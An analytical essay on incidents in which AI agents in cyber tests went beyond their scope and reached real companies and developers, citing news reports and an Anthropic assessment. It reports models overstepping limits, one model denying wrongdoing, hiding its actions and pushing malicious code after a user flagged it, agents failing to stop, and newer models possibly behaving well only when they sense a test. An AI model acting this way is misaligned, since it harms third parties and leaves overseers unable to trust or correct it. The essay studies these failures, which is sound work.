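In this failure, Mythos 5 received true information, and copies of it could interpret that information correctly, whereas a coding agent whose broken test runner always reports success receives false information. Bishop's clause about feedback is also satisfied, since the results came back to the model, but the model responded only to what they implied about its next step. So an agent may correct its actions according to whether it is succeeding without considering whether it should continue. None of the three conditions on action rules this out, because none requires the agent to keep checking that its reasons for starting still hold.

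Part of the explanation seems to be that agents tend to continue what they have started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own steps came in between. The fund-managing agents that copied their earlier trades showed something similar, though Mythos 5's reminder was only a few steps old. People may also be less troubled by a warning sign once a job is half done.

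### Other readings of the incidents

Several outside commentators responding to the July account placed the fault elsewhere. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes OpenAI's similar incident a week earlier as more about containment than about an attacker, and says Anthropic's offered the same lessons. The security experts quoted in Simmons (2026), *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, also emphasised operational controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* records a more sceptical view, that neither company's models would have broken into anything without prompting.

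These readings are right about what would have prevented the incidents, but they don't explain why the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. A properly sealed network would have kept the models off the internet, and without the prompts they would not have attempted the tasks. Similarly, a locked gate would have kept the locksmith out of the building, and he would have stayed at home if nobody had called, but neither fact explains why he ignored the name on the bell.

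A test without the misconfiguration also weakens the case for blaming the set-up alone. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was probably "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have decided that the developers there were still part of the scenario. When one user flagged its contribution as malicious, it denied any wrongdoing, swapped in a new version and claimed to have fixed an accident. It had received clear feedback that it should stop, and used it to make its next attempt more likely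 to succeed. Unlike in Anthropic's four incidents, it also tried to hide what it was doing.

Newer models do better, but it is unclear why. In a simulation of the exercise, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs by Mythos 5, 31% by Claude Opus 5 and 33% by Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true here. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. If it comes from awareness of being tested, the newer models may be avoiding harmful actions because someone might be watching rather than because the actions might do harm.

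Anthropic's guidance for Claude is meant to make it matter less whether Claude can tell a test from a real situation. A passage quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) allows Claude to point out that it may be in a test but calls it prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real". Under this rule, Claude would still act carefully when it was fairly sure it was in a test.

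### Being able to stop

A model can also correct its course by stopping, but the models were not equally able to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. Anthropic is less worried about this incident for that reason. The broken command explains why the run continued, but not why the model accessed someone else's computer in the meantime. Moreover, the model tried to stop because it was making no progress. It considered the possibility that it was attacking unrelated third parties in only about 1% of its reasoning.

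The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, though it looks like the best response in any of the incidents. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within 130 actions (1 − 0.945^13 ≈ 52%). If instead each decision to continue made the next one more likely, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

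The researchers then gave the research model a command that would end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model used it within four steps every time when started from the point where it discovered that its target had gone down, but within ten steps only 40% of the time when started from the point where it was deliberating about whether the internet was real. The command was offered only for impossible tasks, so the model had no explicit permission to stop because the target might be real.
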